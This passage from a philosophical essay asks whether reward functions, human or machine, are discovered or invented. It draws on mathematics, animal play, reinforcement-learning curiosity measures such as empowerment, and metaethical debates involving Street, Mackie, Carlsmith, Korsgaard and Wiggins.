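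A low value predicts that little reward is still to come. The agent had already collected most of the reward in the game, and a woman near the end of a good life may also have little left to look forward to, but that doesn't make her life meaningless. For the same reason, a high value wouldn't show that a life was meaningful. Taylor's Sisyphus can expect reward forever, and Taylor and Wolf disagree about whether his life has meaning.

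Naderi and colleagues contrast their agent with the psychiatrist Viktor Frankl, who survived the Nazi concentration camps. In their account, he kept going because he wanted to see his wife again, not knowing that she had already died. The hope of a reunion is an expectation of future reward, which is what a value function estimates, so this version doesn't show that people need anything more than reward. Frankl's own book, *Man's Search for Meaning*, describes something harder to fit into the theory. On a march to work, he was picturing his wife when he realised that he didn't know whether she was alive, and that it no longer mattered to him. He thought that he would have gone on picturing her just the same if he had known that she was dead. A defender of the reward view can say that thinking about her was itself rewarding, and it probably was. But by his account he cared about his wife herself,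 and an equally pleasant thought about something else wouldn't have taken her place.

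## Are reward functions discovered or invented?

Viktor Frankl's love for his wife may have let him see how much she mattered, or it may have made her matter to him. Zaremba raised a similar question on the Lex Fridman Podcast when he said that some people ask whether their reward functions are real. He answered that they are natural in the way complex numbers and differentiation are, because anyone working out mathematics would likely run into those. This led to the old debate about whether mathematics is invented or discovered.

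"Discovered" can mean several things here, and it is easier to deal with them as separate questions:

- Is there a fact about what a person's reward function is?
- Did a search process such as evolution find it, or did someone make it?
- Would other processes arrive at the same one?
- Are its verdicts correct, so that what it rewards is worth pursuing?

Someone could answer the first three questions in favour of discovery and still have no answer to the last. When male lions take over a pride, they often kill the cubs, which makes the mothers fertile again sooner. Suppose these males find killing cubs rewarding. That would be a fact about their brains, and natural selection would have found this reward. Selection may have found it many times, because males of many other mammals, including some monkeys, kill infants fathered by rivals. If men had evolved the same reward, they could know all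 of this and still ask whether they should kill their stepchildren.

### Is there anything to discover?

In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) imagines a robot called Clippy whose programmers wrote "maximize paperclips!" in a slot reserved for its goal, so anyone can find out what Clippy values by reading the slot. Carlsmith assumes that people have no such slot, because their beliefs, desires and habits of thought are a jumbled mess, but he allows that others may dispute this. Byrnes, for instance, thinks that people's innate drives depend mainly on circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem. Both could be right, because there may be a fact about what rewards a person even if nothing in their brain stores what they would value after thinking it over.

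The same work can be described as discovery or invention. Singh and colleagues searched for the best reward function for their hungry agent, but they also drew up the list of candidates. Sony's researchers made up a reward for overtaking, but it was already one of the possible reward functions, just as every novel is one of the possible sequences of letters. Innate human rewards came from natural selection, a search for which nobody drew up a list of candidates. But people had to invent money before anyone could find it rewarding. We can fairly say that evolution discovered the taste for sugar and that people invented the taste for money, but this doesn't settle whether either taste is worth having.

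### Why complex numbers seem discovered

In the sixteenth century, Italian mathematicians had a formula for solving equations that contain a cube. For x³ = 15x + 4, it gives the cube root of 2 + √−121 plus the cube root of 2 − √−121. This looked like nonsense, because no ordinary number has a negative square. But the equation has an ordinary solution, 4, since 64 = 60 + 4. In 1572, Rafael Bombelli showed that if you calculate with √−1 as though it were a number, the two cube roots come out as 2 + √−1 and 2 − √−1, which add up to 4. He had to use complex numbers to solve a problem about ordinary ones.

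Others reached the same numbers by different routes. Around 1800, Caspar Wessel and Jean-Robert Argand independently pictured them as points on a plane, where multiplying by √−1 is a quarter turn. In the 1830s, William Rowan Hamilton built them from pairs of ordinary numbers. They all ended up with the same system, and none of them could choose how it behaved, which is a good reason to say that they discovered it.

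Even so, what they found depended on which rules they wanted to keep. Hamilton later gave up the rule that a × b equals b × a and got a different system, the quaternions, which programmers now use to rotate objects in computer graphics. Complex numbers and quaternions are both valid mathematics, and nobody has to decide which are the true numbers.

Justin Clarke-Doane argues in *Morality and Mathematics* (2020) that much of mathematics may resemble the parallel postulate, the assumption that through any point not on a straight line there is exactly one line that never meets the first. People tried for two thousand years to prove it from Euclid's other assumptions, until nineteenth-century mathematicians found an equally consistent geometry with many such lines. The postulate is true of one kind of space and false of another, and physicists can investigate which kind we live in. Clarke-Doane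 thinks that disputed axioms about sets may have the same status, each true of a different mathematical universe.

If mathematics contains all of these systems, it is easy to see how people could have true beliefs about it, because almost any consistent set of axioms would describe something. But the same approach doesn't help people decide what to do. Suppose one system of values implies that the daughter should go on nursing her father, and another implies that she should return to work. A geometer can report that triangles differ between two geometries without choosing one, but even if the daughter knew everything about both systems, she would still have to decide whether to go to work or stay home.

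Zaremba's comparison with mathematics could be right without giving anyone a reason to follow their reward function, because a function that rewards only eating bricks exists as a mathematical object just as much as Zaremba's own does. Someone who believes in moral truth can object that ethics differs from geometry because only one system of values is correct. That may be so, but then the reason to follow those values would be that they are correct, and the comparison with mathematics would add no support.

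### Do different creatures end up with the same rewards?

Zaremba said only that people are *likely* to run into complex numbers. The same claim about rewards is testable, because if curiosity is a natural reward in his sense, creatures with very different histories should have it.

There is some evidence that animals have intrinsic motivation. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, cites a 2022 study in which bumblebees rolled small wooden balls without any reward. Samadi Galpayage Dona, Lars Chittka and colleagues gave 45 bees a clear path to food with balls on either side. Bees left the path to roll the balls, and one did so 117 times. Belikov also describes *Portia*, a spider with only about 100,000 neurons that makes long detours to reach its prey. If it finds the wrong number of prey, it spends longer inspecting the scene. In 1999, Jennifer Mather and Roland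 Anderson reported that two of their eight octopuses repeatedly squirted water at a floating bottle, sending it round the tank and back.

The last common ancestor of people, bees and octopuses lived more than 500 million years ago and probably had a very simple nervous system, so play is likely to have evolved more than once. The cases aren't fully independent, though, because insects and vertebrates both learn with the help of dopamine and may have inherited this from their common ancestor. Bees that roll balls may also be practicing for handling flowers. But we would roughly expect practice to feel rewarding before it is useful, given Singh and colleagues' simulation, in which an agent evolved a reward for opening boxes before there was any food in them.

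Machine learning researchers have looked for a reward like this that would work in any environment. One candidate is empowerment, which measures how much an agent's actions affect what happens next. Belikov writes the quantity behind it as

I(A; S′ | s) = H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s)

where s is the present state, A the action and S′ the next state. H measures uncertainty in bits. The first term is how uncertain the next state is before anyone knows the action, and the second is how much uncertainty remains once they know it. Empowerment is the largest value this difference can have, whatever rule the agent uses to choose its actions.

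In the middle of a grid, four moves lead to four different squares, so empowerment is 2 − 0 = 2 bits. In a corner, two of the moves bump into a wall, which leaves three possible outcomes, and empowerment falls to log₂3, or about 1.58 bits. An agent with this reward would therefore prefer the middle, where it has more options.

If the agent now faces a screen that shows one of four pictures at random, whatever the agent does, the next picture has 2 bits of uncertainty. Knowing the agent's action doesn't reduce that uncertainty, so empowerment is 2 − 2 = 0 and the agent has no reason to stay. A simpler kind of curiosity, which rewards whatever the agent fails to predict, would keep it watching forever, which researchers call the noisy TV problem.

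Belikov points out that an agent rewarded for empowerment could settle in a small area with plenty of options and never explore the rest of the world. If the formula were changed slightly to measure the link between the agent's action and its present state, it would reward the agent for always turning left in one room and right in another, which is more like superstition than curiosity. Belikov suggests combining several rewards and making energy scarce so that the agent can't stay in one place, but these experiments are still proposals.

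Bombelli and Hamilton both arrived at the complex numbers, but researchers trying to formalise curiosity have arrived at several different rewards, each of which can fail in a different way. Curiosity may be natural only in the loose sense that many learners benefit from some version of it.

Human connection seems less universal than curiosity. Most octopuses live alone, and mothers usually die around the time their eggs hatch. Hamidi and Deacon give a general reason to expect such differences. A species that lives differently from its neighbours has less competition, so evolution tends to drive species apart, and there is no reason to expect their rewards to stay the same.

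In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin argued that any animal with strong social instincts would acquire a conscience if its intellect became as developed as a human's, but that the duties it felt would vary. If people grew up in the same conditions as hive-bees, he wrote, unmarried women would "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers". Worker honeybees drive the males out in autumn, when the males would only eat the winter stores. The writer Frances Power Cobbe protested that virtue would not survive if people came to believe Darwin's theory.

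### Would the bees be wrong?

J. L. Mackie would have said that nothing in the universe makes the bees wrong or us right. In *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), he argued that in making ordinary moral judgements, people claim to describe values that exist whatever anyone wants, and that there are no such values. If there were, they would be very strange. The value of a brother's life would by itself have to give his sister a reason to spare him, even if she had no desire to. People would also need a special sense to detect such values. Mackie thought that moral codes vary because ways of life vary. He thought people approve of monogamy, for example, because they live monogamously, rather than the other way round. On his view, people have to make morality, and what they make can be better or worse at helping them live together.

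In *Valence & Normativity*, Byrnes suggests why values would seem to be out in the world even if Mackie is right. His example is the moon, which he thinks is cool. He can't look at the moon or even imagine it without getting that impression, so coolness feels like a property of the moon itself. But on his account, he gets the impression only because his brain has learned to raise the valence of any thought that contains the moon.

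Mackie's argument from strangeness may rule out too much. If an engineer shows you good evidence that a bridge is about to collapse, you have a reason to believe it is unsafe, even if you would rather believe it is safe. This reason also applies to you whatever you want. If reasons of that kind are too strange to exist, then nobody has a reason to believe the engineer or to accept Mackie's argument.

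### Steering for Bermuda

Realists, as Street (2006) uses the term in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, hold that some things are valuable independently of all our evaluative attitudes. But evolution has had an enormous influence on those attitudes, and Street asks realists to explain how that influence is related to the truth about value.

If they say there is no relation, it would be an extraordinary coincidence if evolution had given us values that were even roughly correct. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. If they say instead that evolution favoured ancestors who could perceive what was valuable, they are making a scientific claim, and Street thinks another explanation is better. Ancestors who felt that they should look after their children did so, and therefore left more descendants. This explanation works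 equally well whether or not it is independently true that parents should look after their children. By contrast, believing that there is a tiger behind a bush is useful mainly because such beliefs are often true.

One common reply is that the argument would also undermine reasons for belief, since evolution shaped people's judgements about evidence too. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), a handout from a Harvard philosophy course, summarises this reply as saying that it would be "crazy talk" to claim our reasons for belief depend on our attitudes. Street has accepted in later work that they do, but many people will find this harder to accept than anything she says about morality.

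David Enoch has a more direct reply. He assumes that survival is at least somewhat good. Evolution leads creatures to value survival and whatever helps them survive, so their values will roughly match the truth without any coincidence. But evolution would have led us to judge that survival is good whether or not it was true. Darwin's bees could defend their duty to kill their brothers in the same way, by assuming that the good of the hive matters. Realists can reply with Vavova's point that nobody can check their senses without using them. That is fair, but people with working eyes mostly agree about what they see, whereas we and the bees would disagree about whether killing brothers is a duty.

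A third reply comes from David Copp, who, according to *Street's Evolutionary Debunking Argument*, holds that moral truths apply to all human beings but depend largely on our social context. If what is right depends on what societies need, it is no coincidence that social animals have evolved to get much of it right. But a hive's needs differ from a human society's, so Copp's approach seems to imply that killing brothers really would be right for the bees, which is close to what Street herself would say.

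Pain is perhaps the best case for realism. A toothache seems to be bad whatever anyone thinks about it. Street answers that if being in pain includes disliking the sensation, then its badness depends on an attitude. But realists such as Thomas Nagel and Derek Parfit can agree that pain has to feel unpleasant and still hold that its badness doesn't depend on anyone's *judgement* that it is bad. The two sides disagree partly about which attitudes value must be independent of for realism to be true. The critic in a person's brain reacts to things without making judgements about them. If realism requires value to be independent only of judgements, a reward function could help to make something good for a person, and the person's opinion about it could still be mistaken.

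Street's own view is constructivist. It holds that things have value because creatures value them, which makes it easy to explain how evolved creatures come to know about value. But it also implies that someone with perfectly consistent values can't be wrong about what matters most. Street accepts that a tyrant who cared about torture above everything else, and had no values that conflicted with it, would have reason to torture.

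### Advice from a better-informed self

Even if value depends on people, they can make mistakes about it. In 1986, Peter Railton gave the example of Lonnie, a homesick traveller who feels miserable and craves milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, and milk would be hard on his stomach, while clear liquids would make him feel better. Railton imagines a Lonnie who knows everything about his body and circumstances and reasons without error. This better-informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear liquids, and Railton says this is what makes them good for him.

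In *Dispositional theories of value* (1989), David Lewis proposed that our values are what we would value under ideal conditions. He then has to explain what valuing is, which conditions are ideal and who "we" are. He says that valuing something means wanting to want it, and that conditions are ideal when we imagine the thing as fully and vividly as possible. So if a drinker craves whisky but wishes he didn't, he doesn't value it, however much it rewards him.

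These theories explain how a reward function can mislead someone. In one of Carlsmith's examples, Alfred wants his puppy, Doggo, to be happy, but Doggo is a simple robot without feelings, built by mischievous aliens. Alfred may get a reward whenever Doggo wags its tail, but he would stop caring about Doggo's happiness if he knew the truth.

Enoch objected in 2005 that people who think value depends on our attitudes have no good reason to consult an improved self. We make sure a watch has a good battery because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch determined the time, whatever it showed would be right, even with a dying battery. By the same argument, if Lonnie's desires determine what is good for him, we have no good reason to correct them first.

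The answer is simple for Lonnie and Alfred, because Lonnie also wants to feel better, Alfred also wants to make a real dog happy, and more information would help them do so. But ideal-adviser theories are usually meant to do more than correct mistakes about means. Carlsmith's Harriet has a sadistic wish for a colleague to fail, and she wishes she didn't have it. She isn't wrong about any fact, and Carlsmith asks, much as Watson asked Frankfurt, why the second wish should override the first.

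Another difficulty is that different people might value different things even under ideal conditions. *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value* (Egan, 2012) calls this the problem of non-convergence. If Lewis's "we" includes only people who would agree, there may be one set of values for builders and another for carers. *Too many cooks* (Horne, 2022) argues that the problem arises even within one person, because each of us has too many possible ideal selves for their advice to settle what we should do.

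### Too many ideal selves

Someone who knew everything relevant would hardly be human any more, so Carlsmith imagines Galaxy Joe, a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe wants to fill the world with tiny mirrored machines that compute something he can compare only to happiness or abstract jazz, though it probably isn't conscious. Carlsmith would rather have a world of happy puppies, which Galaxy Joe says would be a terrible mistake. Galaxy Joe may have understood something precious, or his values may have become alien. Carlsmith can't settle this by asking which of them is closer to the truth, because on the theory he is testing, Galaxy Joe's attitudes determine the truth.

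The result may also depend on the order in which someone learns things. Suppose Ana gives a weight of 0.5 to other people's interests and plans to read two books. An egoist's novel would halve that weight, and a nurse's memoir would move it halfway to 1. If she reads the novel first, the weight falls to 0.25 and then rises to 0.625. If she reads the memoir first, it rises to 0.75 and then falls to 0.375. She has the same information either way, but if she needs a weight above 0.5 to become a nurse, she will become one only if she reads the novel first.

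A defender of ideal advisers could specify the right procedure for reflection. Carlsmith considers three ways to choose one:

- Look for a procedure that is best whatever anyone thinks of it. But if there is no independent truth about value, it is hard to say what would make it best.
- Use the procedure that the person favours now. But people are often undecided about how to reflect, and they can later decide that their method was a bad one.
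- Use the procedure that their ideal self would favour. But this is circular, like telling a group that can't agree on a voting system to put it to a vote using the best system.

It also isn't enough that the ideal self approves of the procedure that produced it, because someone brainwashed into loving paperclips would probably approve of the brainwashing.

Byrnes reaches a similar conclusion from his model of the brain. When people reflect on their values, they can come to like new ways of thinking, which change how they reflect from then on, so Byrnes thinks they might end up in different places or go round in circles. By contrast, a mathematician who likes certain axioms and whatever follows from them has a definite set of theorems to like. Byrnes also expects different people to reach different conclusions, because their drives for compassion, revenge and status vary in strength. He worries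 that changes in human values over the generations may be closer to a random walk than to progress, and may look like progress only because we judge the past by our current values.

Byrnes goes further and says that the brain builds all of its normative judgements out of valence. On his view, wanting the oppressed to get justice and wanting to sit down after standing too long are made of the same "mind-stuff". His best argument, which he makes with the belt loops, is that reasoning has to start from something that already appeals to the person. He also makes an argument close to Street's, that if there were a moral truth independent of human drives, our reflection would lead to it only by happy coincidence.

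But knowing what a judgement is made of doesn't settle whether it is true. On Byrnes's account, mathematicians also need positive valence to keep working on a proof, and the theorem may still be true. His case therefore depends mostly on the argument about coincidence, which faces the same replies as Street's. Byrnes says he is far from an expert on these questions. He is more convincing when he argues that the absence of moral truth would not be a reason to sit down instead of seeking justice, because people would still have to decide which to do.

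Carlsmith also thinks that people can be mistaken about what to value. He expects almost none of his possible ideal selves to devote their lives to eating bricks, so it would be a mistake for him to do so. But where his ideal selves disagree, he thinks he has to choose which of them to trust, and that this choice partly creates his values. Even if they all agreed, he could reject their advice. One of his friends was distressed by the thought that his own ideal self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith thinks the friend could refuse to follow that ideal self.

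This leaves Carlsmith to explain what could make such a choice better than tossing a coin. He admits he has no worked-out answer, but points out that people making these choices aren't indifferent between the options. How people form their values may also matter. According to the University of Oxford's *The John Locke Lectures* (2025), values that are permissible in themselves may be unable to support genuine consent if a person formed them in the wrong way.

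### Does choosing have rules of its own?

Christine Korsgaard argues that choosing commits people to certain values, whatever they desire. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), she starts with people's ability to step back from a desire and ask whether it gives them a reason to act. To answer, they rely on an idea of who they are, such as a daughter, a nurse or a friend. Nobody has to be a nurse, but without any identity of this kind, a person would have no reason to do one thing rather than another. Korsgaard infers that anyone who acts for reasons must value their own humanity, because their humanity is what makes them need reasons. She then argues that they must also value the humanity of others.

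In these terms, a reward function's outputs are only suggestions, and the person has to decide whether to accept them. Korsgaard also has an answer to Darwin's bee example that Street lacks. On her view, if the sisters and their brothers could all reflect as people do, the sisters would be committed to valuing their brothers' lives, whatever they had evolved to find rewarding.

G. A. Cohen objected that a Mafioso can also live by a demanding idea of who he is, one that requires him to kill. Korsgaard replied that the Mafioso does have an obligation of a kind, but that he would have to give up the identity it comes from if he reflected far enough. Her reply depends on the step from valuing his own humanity to valuing everyone's, and many critics think the argument fails there. In *Self-Constitution* (2009), which Carlsmith discussed as a student in *Choice and Practical Identity in Korsgaard's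 Ethics*, Korsgaard put more emphasis on how people make themselves into agents by acting on principles. Enoch answered this kind of argument by imagining a "shmagent", who does something very like acting without the commitments that Korsgaard thinks action requires. If she tells the shmagent that it isn't really an agent, it can ask why it should want to be one.

### Red postboxes

All of these views treat finding and making as alternatives. The choice is an old one. According to *Do we desire what is good* (Taggart, 2013), Socrates and Aristotle thought that we desire what is good or seems good to us, while Spinoza and Nietzsche thought that we call things good because we already desire them. Taggart quotes the philosopher David Wiggins as saying that "we do not have to choose" between the two.

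Wiggins gave his main defence of this position in "Truth, Invention, and the Meaning of Life", a lecture from 1976. Part of it is a reply to Taylor, who thought that Sisyphus's life would have meaning if he had the will to roll stones. Wiggins objected that this is how life looks from the outside, and that from the inside people don't treat their will as the source of all value. They deliberate about what is worth doing, and often they couldn't go on if they thought things were worth doing only because they wanted to do them. It would therefore be hard for them to believe Taylor's theory while living by it.

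His alternative compares value with colour. We see a postbox as red because it is red, but it counts as red only because some creatures, including us, have eyes and brains that pick out red things. An animal's inability to see red is no evidence that the postbox has no colour. Similarly, Frankl could have loved his wife because she was worth loving, even though nothing would count as worth loving if no creature could love it. On this view, a reward function helps explain why a person can notice certain values, but it doesn't make everything it rewards valuable.

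Ellis, in *Desire, Infinity, and the Meaning of Life*, agrees with Wiggins's criticisms of the usual approach to life's meaning, but argues that an adequate alternative may have to move towards God, which Wiggins would resist. A more common worry is that people agree about colours far more than they agree about what is worth doing. Wiggins accepted that more than one answer to a practical question may be reasonable, which leaves room for people to invent their own way of life.

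Real bees see ultraviolet but not red. If value works like colour, Darwin's imaginary bees might be unable to see why they should spare their brothers, and we might be unable to see why they should kill them. Nobody has to decide whether bees or humans see a postbox better, but we would have to decide what to do if Darwin's bees asked us to help kill their brothers.
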